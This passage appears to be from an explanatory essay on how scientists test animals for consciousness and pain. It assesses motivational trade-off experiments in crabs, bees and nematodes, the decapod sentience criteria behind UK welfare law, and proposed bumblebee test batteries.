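In the last row, passing all three tests is weaker evidence of consciousness than passing one. The tests are hard enough that only 22% of conscious species pass all three, while the intelligent non-conscious species always do, so a perfect record is partly a sign of intelligence.

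A fourth test helps only if it has a different weakness from the first three. In the 5% case, a fourth pass raises confidence from 50% to 75% if the intelligent non-conscious species do no better on the new test than other non-conscious species. If they always pass the new test too, a fourth pass lowers confidence to 39%.

### When is agreement a bad sign?

Tests for consciousness can correlate because they share a source of error, and the arithmetic shows that passing several of them is then weaker evidence than it seems. This creates a tension in desideratum 3b, because researchers also look for correlations as a sign that several tests detect consciousness.

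It helps to work out how strong a correlation to expect. In the example, 280 of the 1,000 species pass the first test. How many of those also pass the second depends on what the tests have in common:

- If they have nothing in common, 78 species pass both.
- If both detect consciousness and their errors are independent, 104 do.
- If they are fully redundant, all 280 do.

So two tests of this quality that share nothing except consciousness should correlate only weakly. If researchers found a much stronger correlation, the tests would either be more accurate than they had thought or have something else in common. Two excellent tests of consciousness would also agree strongly. If conscious species passed each test with probability 0.95 and other species with probability 0.05, 79% of the species that passed one would pass the other. But two tests of intelligence could agree just as well, so strong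 agreement alone wouldn't show that the tests measure consciousness.

The amount of agreement between tests can't settle which explanation is right. To find out, researchers have to change one possible cause while holding the others constant. Masking does this fairly well, because it changes an animal's perception without changing its intelligence or ancestry. Species differ in all three at once, so comparing them is a poor way to separate the causes. Correlations across stimulus conditions are therefore usually better evidence than correlations across species, although researchers still need to compare species to find out how widely the cluster occurs.

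### Improving the tests as they spread

Bayne and colleagues turn the search for correlations into a general method, the *iterative natural kind strategy*. A natural kind is a group of things that share an underlying nature, not just a superficial resemblance. Negro and Mudrik give the example of gold, which is yellowish and malleable because it is the element with atomic number 79. People could notice that these properties go together long before they knew about atomic numbers. If consciousness is also a natural kind, researchers may be able to find the properties that go with it before they have a complete theory.

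The strategy works like this:

1. Researchers give many plausible tests to people whose state nobody disputes, such as healthy adults who are awake or under anaesthesia.
2. They put more trust in the tests that agree with one another.
3. They give these tests, and perhaps some new ones, to a neighbouring population, such as unresponsive patients.
4. They revise their trust in each test according to how well it agrees with the others there. This can also change how far they trust it in the first population.
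5. They move on to a less similar population and repeat the process.

In an illustration by Bayne and colleagues, four tests agree in healthy adults. The second and fourth still agree in three neighbouring populations, but the first stops agreeing with them in one of these and the third in two. A fifth test, which researchers couldn't use on healthy adults, agrees with none of the others. Researchers would then trust the second and fourth tests most, but would still have to ask whether those two agree because they detect consciousness or because they make the same mistake. Bayne and colleagues therefore recommend using independent tests, which are less likely to go wrong in the same way.

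Their model is the history of the thermometer. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched what felt hot or cold, and later trusted them enough to correct their own feelings. Mckilliam argues in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science* that refining measurements gradually faces serious challenges when researchers have such limited access to what they want to measure. The challenge is greatest in species distantly related to humans, because people's first impression of whether a crab is conscious is less reliable than their sense of whether water is warm.

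### Where should the testing start?

Brown and colleagues accept the strategy but want its first phase to include a wide range of animals. Researchers already have many plausible tests for animals, including tests for learning, decision-making, planning, metacognition and signs of dreamlike sleep. They can use these tests on many species and at different ages, which makes clusters easier to find. Brown and colleagues criticise a chart in which Bayne's team rated the perturbational complexity index as potentially usable on AI systems but not on birds. They think the chart implies that researchers should study AI systems and coma patients before most animals, which they call a "massive misstep".

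In *Animals and the iterative natural kind strategy*, Bayne, Seth and colleagues (2024) reply that they never meant to leave animals until last, and that they had grouped our close animal relatives with infants and unresponsive patients. They do insist on starting with healthy adults, arguing that researchers associate rapid-eye-movement sleep with experience only because people have reported their dreams. They add that anyone who gives adult humans priority has a reason to rank all other beings too. If Brown and colleagues want "a wide range" of animals in the first phase, they have to say which ones, and whether these include placozoans, tiny animals with no nervous system.

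Each side is partly right. Healthy, awake adults would pass nearly every test, so comparing them with one another would reveal no correlations. In humans, the differences have to come from sleep, anaesthesia or masking, and testing a wide range of species would supply many more. But species also differ in intelligence, memory and ancestry, and a cluster of abilities found only in animals could reflect any of these. The link between a cluster and consciousness comes from human reports. It therefore makes sense to identify the abilities in humans first, then test many animals early, without waiting to perfect the tests on patients.

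The remaining disagreement is about which populations are closest to healthy adults. Bayne and colleagues admit that a newborn baby is closer to them than an adult octopus is on some measures and further on others. *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness* (2026) identifies this as a gap in the strategy. *How to discover the natural kind of consciousness under population shifts* tries to fill the gap by proposing that researchers state how similar two populations are, and let this limit how much results from one change their confidence about the other.

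### Should anyone count the desiderata?

Dung argues that passing a test is stronger evidence of consciousness when the test satisfies more desiderata. The arithmetic suggests that this is right if each further desideratum makes a false positive less likely in a way that the others did not.

A simple count of the desiderata met would be misleading, partly because some of them overlap. A human double dissociation (1c) shows that people perform differently without consciousness, so adding a point for 1b would largely count the same experiments twice. Metacognition (2c) probably requires some information integration (2b), since a monkey that declines a memory test has to combine the state of its memory with what it knows about the rewards. Masking (3a) adds nothing to a test that detects only good eyesight. Correlation (3b) isn't a feature of any single test, so it can't earn one test a point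 over another in the same battery.

Counting the desiderata that each test satisfies can even rank two tests in the wrong order. One test might satisfy three desiderata by showing flexible behaviour, attention and integration. If conscious animals pass it with probability 0.8 and non-conscious ones with probability 0.5, a pass raises confidence that an animal is conscious from 20% to only 29%. Another might satisfy only two, 1a and 1b, but rest on excellent human experiments. If those probabilities are 0.5 and 0.05 for this test, a pass raises confidence from 20% to 71%.

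Using several tests for the same property also has a limit. Suppose 90% of conscious species and 30% of non-conscious ones integrate information widely, and several tests bear on consciousness only by detecting such integration. Even if the tests made it certain that an animal integrates information widely, the likelihood ratio would be at most 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3. An observer who was initially 20% confident that the animal is conscious could be at most 43% confident after it passed ten such tests. For the same reason, Dung thinks that some widely used criteria for animal pain succeed or fail together.

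Negro and Mudrik propose weighting tests instead of counting them. Their model would weight each test's result by how informative the test is for the being in question, then combine the results into a probability that the being is conscious. For an unresponsive patient, for example, following commands might count for more than sniffing differently at pleasant and unpleasant smells. They leave the details to future research. Weights would account for some tests being more informative than others, but not for redundant tests. Ten tests of integration could each get a fair weight and still add up to far too much.

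*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes a model that allows for this. It arranges signs of consciousness in levels, and the signs within a level correlate because they depend on a common factor. Ten signs of integration can make an observer almost certain that an animal integrates information, but they affect confidence that the animal is conscious only through that one fact. But the modellers have to decide on the arrangement in advance, while researchers using the natural kind strategy try to discover it from the results. If the modellers wrongly treat two signs as independent, the model will count the same evidence twice, however carefully they choose the weights.

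## How strong are the tests now used for animal pain?

In a *motivational trade-off*, an animal weighs a harmful stimulus against a reward. Researchers have cited such behaviour as evidence of pain in fish, crabs and insects. The trade-off is also one of eight criteria that helped to bring crabs and lobsters under British animal welfare law. Dung finds that both the trade-off test and the eight criteria fall well short of his desiderata.

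### Trade-offs in rats, fish and crabs

In the 1980s and 1990s, Michel Cabanac and others looked for signs that animals compare very different needs in a common currency of pleasure and displeasure. Brown and Birch (2025), in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?*, describe an experiment in which thirsty rats had to cross a tunnel to reach a drink. The experimenters varied the temperature of the tunnel and the sweetness of the drink. Rats drank a little more with each increase in warmth or sweetness, regularly enough to predict how much they would drink at new combinations. They seemed to be weighing warmth against sweetness, not just losing interest in sweetness once the tunnel got too cold.

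Millsopp and Laming (2008) gave goldfish electric shocks in the part of the aquarium where they fed. According to Dung, the fish tried to feed there less often when the shocks were stronger, but more often and for longer when they had gone without food. A fixed reflex would have driven them away however hungry they were.

Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells and prefer some kinds to others. In 2009, Appel and Elwood gave crabs shocks of increasing voltage inside their shells. On average, crabs left a preferred *Littorina* shell at 17.7 volts and a less desirable *Gibbula* shell at 15.0 volts, as if they would tolerate a stronger shock to keep a better shell.

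The statistical evidence for this difference is not very strong. Appel and Elwood reported p = 0.0465 from a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. *Sentience in decapod crustaceans* (Crump, Browning and colleagues, 2022) points out that a two-tailed test would have given p = 0.093, which researchers would not normally call significant. But a separate experiment with constant 8-volt shocks supports the finding, since Elwood and Appel again saw fewer crabs leave the preferred kind of shell.

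The two kinds of shell also differ in shape, so a *Littorina* shell might simply deliver a weaker shock. But in the first experiment, the crabs' first visible reaction did not depend on the kind of shell, and it probably would have if one kind had weakened the shock.

Magee and Elwood avoided the problem of shape in *Trade-offs between predator avoidance and electric shock avoidance in hermit crabs* (2016) by varying the smell of the water. A crab that smells a predator has a reason to stay in its shell. Crabs that smelled a shore crab, which eats them, were more likely to stay, even when the shocks reached 25 volts, but so were crabs that smelled undiluted mussel, which is food. Among the crabs that left, the smell of the predator did not change the voltage at which they left. A strong smell of any kind may just make hermit crabs less active, so Crump and colleagues have only medium confidence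 that hermit crabs make trade-offs.

### What memory adds in bumblebees

Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022), in *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, tested 41 bees, one at a time, in an arena with four feeders:

1. Two feeders of one colour always held 40% sugar solution. Two feeders of another colour held 10, 20, 30 or 40%, depending on the group the bee was in.
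2. At first all the feeders were at room temperature, and each bee made between five and ten trips from the nest.
3. After a 45-minute break, the experimenters heated the first two feeders to 55 °C and let the bee forage again.

When all four feeders held 40% sugar, the bees took half their meals from two of them before those two were heated and 30% once they were hot, so the bees avoided the heat. In the other groups, the hot feeders held sweeter food than the cool ones, and the bees used the hot feeders more when the difference in sweetness was larger. The bees had also preferred the sweeter feeders before the heating, but the sweetness of the alternative mattered more once the 40% feeders were hot (p = 0.039, 32 bees). Every group had the unheated stage first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the change between stages, but they can't easily explain why the groups differed.

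A bee can't smell how much sugar a feeder holds, so it has to taste the solution or remember it. The bees landed without feeding an average of 2.45 times on their first trip and 1.09 times on their last, which suggests that they had learned to choose by colour or position. In a follow-up that Brown and Birch describe, the feeders were empty during the test, and bees still landed in the same pattern. Only ten bees took part, but this is better evidence of memory because there was no sugar to taste.

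Dung thinks the bee experiment is more demanding than the ones with fish and crabs because it requires memory. A shocked crab feels the shock while it sits in the shell, so a fairly simple circuit could combine the influences of the shock and the shell. The bee chooses before it feels the heat or tastes the sugar, so it must use what it has learned about both to choose where to land.

The bee may still not weigh heat against sugar when it chooses. Over several trips, it could have learned a single value for each colour, lowered by the heat and raised by the sugar, and then flown to the colour with the higher value. That would be closer to a habit than to goal-directed action. An experimenter could check by teaching bees about the sugar and the heat separately, with different cues, and then presenting both cues together for the first time.

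Gibbons and colleagues conclude that a bee's brain can adjust the bee's response to harmful heat, and that this is consistent with pain. But a change in response doesn't necessarily mean a change in feeling. *Descending control of nociception in insects?* cites research in which a change of context altered reflexes to a harmful stimulus but not reported pain, and other research in which it altered reported pain but not reflexes.

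### The nematode's trade-off

The philosopher Elizabeth Irvine argues that the nematode *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, makes trade-offs too. In the experiments that Brown and Birch describe, worms had to cross a harmful barrier of copper or fructose to reach the source of a smell that usually signals food. They crossed more often when the smell was stronger, when the barrier was weaker, or when they hadn't eaten for a few hours.

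Researchers have mapped the worm's whole nervous system, so they can explain how it does this. In some cases three neurons are enough. One responds to the smell and makes the worm more likely to go forward, another responds to the barrier and makes it more likely to turn back, and a third adds up the two signals. In a well-fed worm, a feedback loop strengthens the barrier signal. Hunger suppresses the loop, so the worm takes more risks. Nothing in the circuit seems to represent the food or its location.

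Irvine believes the worm lacks consciousness, and so treats its success as a reason to distrust the test. Kristin Andrews instead concludes from the worm's successes on tests of pain that nematodes may be conscious. Brown and Birch think it would be wrong to drop a test merely because *C. elegans* passes, since nobody can rule out that it feels something. They put more weight on how it passes. The worm makes its trade-off by adding two signals in three neurons, and nobody who proposed trade-offs as evidence of pain meant a mechanism like that.

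Dung concludes that trade-offs could become an important test if researchers defined them more narrowly, so that three conditions hold:

- The animal has to integrate contents from numerous cognitive systems.
- People can be shown to need consciousness to make such trade-offs.
- *C. elegans* cannot make them.

The bees' trade-off may satisfy the last condition, because there is no evidence either way on whether the worm can make a trade-off from memory. If the first condition holds, the last probably does too, because a circuit of three neurons can't draw on many cognitive systems. The condition about people has the least evidence behind it.

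### How the trade-off scores

The scores below are Dung's, except that he leaves 3b unscored. The entry there follows Brown and Birch.

| Desideratum | Satisfied? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Human-like, non-reflexive response | Yes | The response to the same shock varies with hunger or the quality of the shell. |
| 1b. Dependence on consciousness in humans | No | There is no direct evidence that people need consciousness to make trade-offs. |
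| 1c. Double dissociation | No | The experiments don't compare conscious with unconscious perception. |
| 2a. Selective attention | No | It is unclear whether trade-offs require selective attention, so making one can't serve as evidence of it. |
| 2b. Information integration | Possibly | Trade-offs seem to combine different kinds of information, but the worm needs very little integration. |
| 2c. Metacognition | No | The animal doesn't have to monitor its own mental states. |
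| 3a. Controlled manipulation of awareness | No | An experimenter can't mask hunger or an electric shock. |
| 3b. Correlation between tests | Unknown | Nobody knows whether species that make trade-offs also tend to pass tests such as trace conditioning. |

Not everyone accepts Dung's score on 1b. In *Animal sentience research*, a reply to their critics, Crump, Browning and colleagues (2022) say they have found no evidence that people can unconsciously weigh a risk of injury against a reward. They argue that if animals were like unconscious humans, we wouldn't expect them to do things that humans have never done unconsciously.

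The argument would be persuasive if many experimenters had looked for unconscious trade-offs and found none. But Brown and Birch say it is unclear whether anyone has looked, and Birch co-wrote both papers. The experiments would also be hard to run, because researchers have no reliable way to tell conscious pain or pleasure from unconscious, and they disagree about whether the unconscious kind exists. So Dung's score seems right for now.

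Pain might even make trade-offs harder. It makes people worse at telling high tones from low ones, and at noticing whether a letter matches the one they saw two letters earlier. People in pain also take more risks and give too much weight to stopping their current pain. Brown and Birch suggest that pain may disrupt careful deliberation but still drive a cruder kind of choice, in which other wants have less influence as the pain gets stronger. That would still be a kind of trade-off, and perhaps the only kind many animals can make. If so, a finely balanced trade-off, like the rats', isn't obviously better evidence of pain than a clumsy one.

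If pain works by competing for attention, trade-offs would also be more relevant to 2a than Dung allows. In their reply, Crump and colleagues say that the hermit crab results fit this idea as well as they fit Cabanac's common currency. Until researchers can distinguish the two experimentally, Dung has good reason not to count 2a as satisfied.

His score on 3a fits the goldfish better than the bees. Nobody can mask a shock, but the bees were following coloured cues, and an experimenter could in principle mask a colour. The bee experiment didn't mask the colours, so it doesn't satisfy 3a either, but the obstacle there is practical.

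### Eight criteria for pain

Crump and colleagues designed their criteria to judge the evidence for *sentience*, the capacity to feel, and focused on pain. The last column of the table gives Dung's assessment.

| Criterion | What the animal has or does | Desiderata satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nociception | It has receptors that respond to harmful stimuli. | None |
| 2. Sensory integration | It has brain regions that can combine information from different senses. | 2b, if the integration is of the right kind |
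| 3. Integrated nociception | Nerve pathways connect the receptors to those regions. | 2b, on the same condition |
| 4. Analgesia | Its own brain chemicals, or drugs such as painkillers, change its response to harm. | None |
| 5. Motivational trade-offs | It weighs harm against reward flexibly. | 1a, and possibly 2b |
| 6. Flexible self-protection | It tends or guards the injured part of its body. | 1a |
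| 7. Associative learning | It learns what predicts harm, or new ways to avoid it. | 1a |
| 8. Analgesia preference | When injured, it seeks out painkillers or gives up other things for them. | 1a |

Crump and colleagues grade a group of animals against eight criteria. They rate their confidence that the group meets each one, from "no confidence" to "very high", based on how much evidence there is and how good it is. They then count the criteria rated high or very high. Seven or eight amount to very strong evidence of sentience, five or six to strong evidence, three or four to substantial evidence, and two to some evidence. With one or none, sentience is "unknown or unlikely". Laboratory rats would meet all eight.

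Low confidence often just means that nobody has done the research. For instance, Crump and colleagues have low confidence that decapods (crabs, lobsters, shrimps and their relatives) meet criterion 3, because they found no study that traces the pathways.

The evidence for criterion 6 in true crabs shows how several imperfect studies can together provide strong evidence. Edible crabs, which can shed an injured claw, touched the wound more often if someone had pulled the claw off than if they had shed it themselves. Shore crabs injected with an irritant in one claw rubbed that claw with the other. Crump and colleagues found no single study fully convincing, but five together gave them very high confidence that true crabs meet the criterion.

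This confidence is about whether the crabs protect their wounds, not whether they feel them. Dung gives the criterion only 1a, because nobody has shown that people need consciousness for this kind of behaviour.

### Where Dung's scores are open to dispute

Dung argues that criteria 2, 3 and 5 are either all good evidence of consciousness or all poor evidence. All three treat integration as a sign of consciousness, but the list doesn't specify how much integration is enough. If an animal could meet one of them without being conscious, it might well meet all three.

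This is right about the tests' rationale, but a counterexample need not weaken them equally. The nematode's three neurons are a reason to doubt that simple trade-offs are evidence of consciousness, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a large brain region combining sight, touch and smell has something to do with consciousness. The evidence that an animal passes each test can also differ in strength. Crump and colleagues have very high confidence that crayfish integrate information from several senses, but low confidence that they make trade-offs.

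Dung is harsher on criteria 1 and 4, giving them zero. Crump and colleagues reply that receptors for harm slightly raise the probability of pain, just as eyes do for conscious vision. The word "slightly" matters because insects, nematodes and several other kinds of worm also have such receptors.

Criterion 4 covers evidence of very different quality. In one experiment, morphine made shore crabs less likely to enter a shelter where they might get a shock, but it also left them limp, so it may only have sedated them. The evidence from crayfish is better. After repeated exposure to electrical fields, they avoided the bright arms of a maze, and a drug that treats anxiety in people made the crayfish willing to explore again. Dung's description of this as merely a fact about how the animal detects harm is hard to accept, although a simple mechanism that raises sensitivity to threats might explain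 the behavior.

Dung's score for criterion 8 fits poorly with the rest of his argument. An injured animal can meet the criterion by learning to prefer a place that offers a painkiller. Dung counts this conditioned place preference as evidence of information integration, so by his own standard an animal that passes in this way should get 2b as well as 1a. Crump and colleagues regard the criterion as compelling in its own right, but they found no evidence that any decapod meets it.

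The right score for criterion 7 depends on what the animal learned. Under the original wording, simple classical conditioning counts, though people can probably do it unconsciously, but so does trace conditioning, which Dung thinks satisfies 1b. After several critics objected, Crump and colleagues proposed an amendment that excludes the simplest conditioning and treats trace conditioning, reversal learning and learning from the results of one's own actions as stronger evidence. They say the amendment would not materially change their assessment of decapods.

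How much these disputes matter is clearer if we drop the two criteria that Dung gives nothing:

| Decapods | Criteria met with high or very high confidence | Published grade | Criteria left without 1 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True crabs | 1, 2, 4, 6, 7 | Strong | 2, 6, 7 |
| Hermit crabs and relatives | 1, 2, 6 | Substantial | 2, 6 |
| Clawed lobsters and crayfish | 1, 2, 4 | Substantial | 2 |
| Spiny lobsters | 1, 2 | Some | 2 |
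| Caridean shrimps | 1, 2 | Some | 2 |
| Penaeid shrimps | 1 | Unknown or unlikely | None |

There is still a reasonable case that true crabs feel pain. For lobsters and crayfish, the only "substantial" evidence is that they have brain regions that combine information from different senses, unless one accepts the research on anxiety. No group is in the table because of evidence about trade-offs, since even hermit crabs reach only medium confidence on that test.

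Irvine similarly argues that nematodes meet three of the criteria, so under the scheme there would be substantial evidence that they are sentient. Crump and colleagues answer that the grades are a rule of thumb, and that the nematode's failure on other criteria would be a good reason to depart from the grades. They also refuse to give the criteria numerical weights, which they consider arbitrary. That is understandable, but counting the criteria met is also arbitrary, because it gives receptors for harm as much weight as a preference for painkillers.

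### Evidence for policy and evidence for science

Crump and colleagues designed the criteria so that existing studies could inform animal welfare law. They agree that masking and similar methods would provide compelling evidence. But hardly anyone has used these methods on invertebrates, so a list that required them would leave lawmakers with almost no evidence.

Dung accepts this. He thinks the criteria are suitable for deciding which animals to protect as a precaution, but too weak to establish scientifically which animals are conscious. These judgements are compatible, because someone who thinks that boiling a conscious lobster alive would be very bad may want to forbid it even if they are only 30% confident that lobsters are conscious. The precautionary purpose lowers the confidence needed to act, but it doesn't strengthen the evidence. When Crump and colleagues call the evidence for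 true crabs "strong" and Dung calls the criteria "rather weak evidence", they are partly applying different standards. A lawmaker could easily take "strong" to mean that crabs almost certainly feel pain, which the grade doesn't establish.

The criteria have influenced UK law. Birch, Browning and colleagues applied them to more than 300 studies for the UK government in *Review of the evidence of sentience in cephalopod molluscs and decapod crustaceans* (2021). According to WikiAnimal's page on the review, they found very strong evidence of sentience in octopuses and recommended treating all cephalopods and decapods as sentient. Crump and colleagues report that the government added decapods to its Animal Welfare (Sentience) Bill as a direct result. The bill became law in 2022.

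The recommendation includes penaeid shrimps, which meet only one criterion. Crump and colleagues defend such generalisations by noting that there are about 15,000 species of decapod and scientists have tested very few. People also assume that untested mammals can suffer, largely because of research on rats. But penaeid shrimps belong to a different suborder from all the other decapods in the table, so generalising to them is a fairly large extrapolation. Including them seems defensible as a precaution, but it adds little to the scientific case.

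The law's effects are also uncertain. *Decapods as food, companions and research animals* (Cooper, Tinarwo and Ventura, 2022) discusses implications for humane slaughter and for people who keep decapods. Crump and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows whether the law will protect the animals from harmful practices.

Researchers have since applied the criteria to insects, and *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees* (Gibbons, Pasquini and colleagues, 2024) added evidence on criterion 6. By the end of 2022, the reviews had covered cephalopods, decapods and insects and found no case where the evidence leaned towards an animal failing a criterion. Crump and colleagues suggest that the animals may really be sentient, or that negative results are harder to publish. The criteria may also be too easy to meet, at least for animals with brains.

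Brown and Birch (2025) propose a stricter version of the trade-off test. They would give a trade-off more weight if the animal represents the options it is choosing between, draws on several senses or on memory, and lets the harm dominate its choice more as the harm gets worse. They judge that the trade-offs made by rats, iguanas, fish, hermit crabs and bees have some of these features, and that those made by nematodes have none.

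## When should a test be improved, supplemented or replaced?

Dung says researchers should improve some tests, and replace others or complement them with tests that cover different desiderata, but he doesn't say how to choose. The following procedure is reconstructed from the reasons behind his desiderata, and he doesn't propose it himself.

1. Ask whether the result has any bearing on consciousness. If a non-conscious animal would be just as likely to pass, replace the test.
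2. Check whether beings presumed not to be conscious can pass. If several kinds of them can, replace the test. If they can pass only an easy version, keep the harder version.
3. Identify the missing desideratum. If researchers can add it without changing what the test measures, improve the test.
4. If they can't add it, but the reasoning behind the test is still sound, keep the test and supplement it with another that has the missing feature.

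The questions about replacement come first because refining a test is wasted effort if its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Adding more tests of that kind doesn't help either. If an animal would show each of ten responses just as readily without awareness, each response has a ratio of 1, and the product of the ten ratios is also 1. This matters because, as Mason and Lavery note, researchers often list many different responses and treat them as more convincing together.

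| Test | Main problem | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Trace conditioning | Animal studies don't compare consciously perceived signals with masked ones. | Improve it by adding a masked condition. |
| Motivational trade-offs | Nobody can mask hunger or an electric shock. | Supplement it with tests that allow masking. |
| Nociception | Receptors can respond to harm without any experience of pain. | Replace it as evidence of experience. |
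| Unlearned avoidance | Single-celled organisms, severed spinal cords, decerebrate animals and unaware people all show it. | Replace it. |

Adding a masked condition to trace conditioning counts as an improvement because the test still measures learning across a gap between stimuli. The test should also require the animal to learn how long the gap lasts, since sleeping people and decerebrate guinea pigs can pass less strict versions.

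Trade-off tests are harder to classify. Decerebrate rats take in more sugar solution when they are hungry, so researchers should drop any test that only checks whether hunger changes a response. Tests that require an animal to weigh harm against reward from memory are worth keeping, because nobody has shown that decerebrate rats can do this.

Pain from injury requires nociception, so the absence of nociception can be evidence against such pain. Mason and Lavery note that at least some sharks and rays seem to lack the receptors, which is a reason to doubt that injuries hurt them, but not that they consciously see.

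To replace unlearned avoidance, researchers could look for a behavior that intact animals show and decerebrate ones don't. Decerebrate rats lick a wound and attack, but according to Woolf, quoted by Mason and Lavery, they go back to grooming as soon as the harmful stimulus stops. They don't stay still, keep licking the injury or avoid the experimenter. An animal's behavior in the minutes after an injury may therefore be better evidence than its first reaction.

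Another candidate replacement is a test of whether an animal can learn an arbitrary new action. *Operant Conditioning in Honey Bees (Apis mellifera L.)* reports that honeybees can learn to push a cap to reach hidden food. Mason and Lavery found little evidence that beings presumed to be non-conscious can learn such actions. In one possible exception, decerebrate duck embryos learned to flex a foot to avoid shocks to a wing, though they may only have modified a reflex. But few researchers have looked for such evidence, so this replacement is still provisional.

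### Adding feelings to tests of self-recognition and memory

Sometimes researchers want to change what a test measures. Mason and Lavery argue that the usual tests of self-recognition and memory can provide evidence that an animal consciously sees, smells or senses its own movements, but not that anything feels good or bad to it. They suggest adding something unpleasant to the tests.

In the usual mirror test, the experimenter puts a mark on an animal where it can see the mark only in a mirror, then watches whether it investigates its own body. Cleaner wrasse, which are small reef fish, have passed. Mason and Lavery's "mirror test with biting parasite" would go further:

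1. The fish gets used to a mirror.
2. The experimenter repeatedly puts a black triangle and a white circle on the fish's head, where it can see them only in the mirror. The triangle causes discomfort and the circle doesn't.
3. The experimenter then puts a harmless copy of each mark on the fish's tail, where it can see them directly.
4. As a control, the experimenter also puts the marks on an object or the side of the tank.

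If the fish reacts more to the triangle than to the circle, but only on its own body, it has probably connected a mark it saw in the mirror with discomfort in its body. The mirror makes this learning more demanding, but the discomfort might still have been unconscious, because decerebrate animals and unaware people can also learn that a cue predicts a shock.

The memory test is based on an experiment on rats by Ergorul and Eichenbaum. A rat encountered four odours in different places, one after another. It then chose between two of them and earned a reward for picking the one it had encountered earlier. In Mason and Lavery's version, the animal would encounter each odour while in a different state, such as being hungry or under threat of injury, and later pick the one it had encountered in the worse state.

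An animal could pass by avoiding whichever odour it had learned to value less, without remembering how it had felt. A better design might use two states that the animal avoids about equally, such as hunger and mild pain, and reward it for picking the odour that went with hunger. Learning a single value for each odour wouldn't then be enough to pass, though the animal might still be remembering an unconscious bodily state.

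Experimenters have already trained rats to press one lever when they are in a particular drug-induced state and another when they aren't. Rats trained with a drug that causes anxiety also pressed the drug lever after exposure to a cat. Rats trained to press a lever during an alcohol hangover also pressed it during morphine withdrawal and after an eight-hour time shift like jet lag. These lever presses look a little like reports of a feeling, but the rats might be responding to an unconscious signal, as patients with blindsight seem to do when they guess.

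Mason and Lavery suggest three safeguards: requiring more than 90% accuracy, letting the animal opt out when errors are penalized, and adding a delay before it chooses among several responses. They chose 90% because unaware people and decerebrate pigeons seem to reach 60 or 70% at best in similar tasks. The threshold is the weakest safeguard, since a strong unconscious signal could produce accurate choices. The delay has better support, since patients with blindsight fail reaching tasks after a delay of only two seconds.

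### Experiments on people

All these proposals need checking on humans, or they will have the same weakness as the trade-off test. Mason and Lavery suggest giving volunteers a lever, a button and a switch with almost no instructions. One control would produce a subliminal reward, such as a masked smiling face. Another would produce a subliminal punishment, such as a masked angry face, and the third would do nothing. If volunteers came to prefer the rewarding control without being aware of the rewards, learning a new action would be poor evidence of conscious feeling.

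Existing experiments with subliminal rewards don't settle this, because the experimenters usually told the volunteers which action to perform. If people failed to learn in the new experiment, the result would be hard to interpret, since a masked smile may be too weak a reward. The experimenter should first check that people can learn from the same faces when the faces are clearly visible.

Mason and Lavery also want to test Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka's proposal that learning through *secondary reinforcers* requires consciousness. These are originally neutral cues that an animal will work to obtain or avoid because of what they predict. An experimenter could check whether a cue that people have perceived only subliminally can ever teach them a new action. For the memory test, people could try to recall the order of masked odours or images. If they succeeded, a rat's success would be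 weaker evidence of consciousness.

### A battery for one species

The buff-tailed bumblebee, *Bombus terrestris*, is a good species for a battery. Researchers have tested its trade-offs, attention and ability to link the senses, and commercial suppliers sell whole colonies. The following five tests would cover most of Dung's list:

- **Timed trace conditioning:** A coloured light flashes, and sugar arrives six seconds later. The bee passes if it learns to extend its tongue at about the right time.
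- **Star task:** A flash appears on one side and sugar on the other. The bee passes if a clear flash helps it find the sugar and a masked one sends it the wrong way.
- **Trade-off from memory:** The bee chooses between hot feeders with sweet food and cool feeders with weaker food, using only their remembered colours.
- **Cross-modal recognition:** The bee learns in the dark which shape goes with sugar, then has to choose that shape by sight.
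- **Opt-out task:** The bee can decline a difficult colour choice for a small, certain reward.

In the matrix, "shown" and "disputed" refer to evidence from this species, except in row 1b, where it comes from humans. "Untested" means there seems to be no published experiment on the point. A dash means the test isn't meant to have that feature.

| Desideratum | Timed trace conditioning | Star task | Trade-off from memory | Cross-modal recognition | Opt-out task |
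|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a. Human-like, non-reflexive response | Untested | Untested | Shown | Shown | Untested |
| 1b. Dependence on consciousness in humans | Disputed | Shown | Untested | Disputed | Disputed |
| 1c. Double dissociation | – | Untested | – | – | – |
| 2a. Selective attention | – | Disputed | – | – | – |
| 2b. Information integration | – | – | Disputed | Shown | – |
| 2c. Metacognition | – | – | – | – | Untested |
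| 3a. Controlled manipulation of awareness | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| 3b. Correlation between tests | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |

The matrix would have more positive results if it counted other bees. Honeybees have opted out of difficult choices and passed a loose version of trace conditioning, and the common eastern bumblebee, *Bombus impatiens*, can time rewards. These successes are a reason to try the tests on the buff-tailed bumblebee, but they don't count as results for that species.

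The best evidence on integration comes from cross-modal recognition. Birch cites an experiment by Solvi and others in which bumblebees recognised objects across sight and touch. The evidence from the trade-off is less clear, because the bees may have relied on a single learned value for each colour.

The evidence on attention is mixed. In *Modality-specific attention in foraging bumblebees*, Nityananda and Chittka (2015) had bees look for the more rewarding flowers while avoiding robotic "spiders". The bees couldn't do both when both tasks relied on vision, but they could when scent marked the better flowers. This suggests that the bees had to divide a limited visual capacity between the tasks. In *Learning modifies attention during bumblebee visual search*, Robert, Tarapata and Nityananda (2024) found that as bees learned which flowers were rewarding, they spent more time inspecting those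 flowers and less time inspecting unrewarding ones.

Neither experiment shows that a flash attracts a bee's attention, which the star task requires. Robert, Callendret and colleagues found no such effect in *Testing Bottom-up Cuing Effects on Target Detection and Discrimination in Bumblebees* (2026). A blue square appeared for 200 milliseconds on the same side as a coming target, on the opposite side or not at all. Bees found darker targets more easily, but the square didn't significantly affect which side they chose or which way they first flew.

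The experiment could have missed a small effect, since each combination of cue and contrast had only 20 to 26 trials. The cue may also have suited bees poorly. A bar that flashed repeatedly did attract fruit flies' attention, so repeated flashes are worth trying. If no cue attracts bumblebees, a masked flash can't send them the wrong way, and researchers should replace the star task for this species instead of recording a failure.

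### The most informative next experiment

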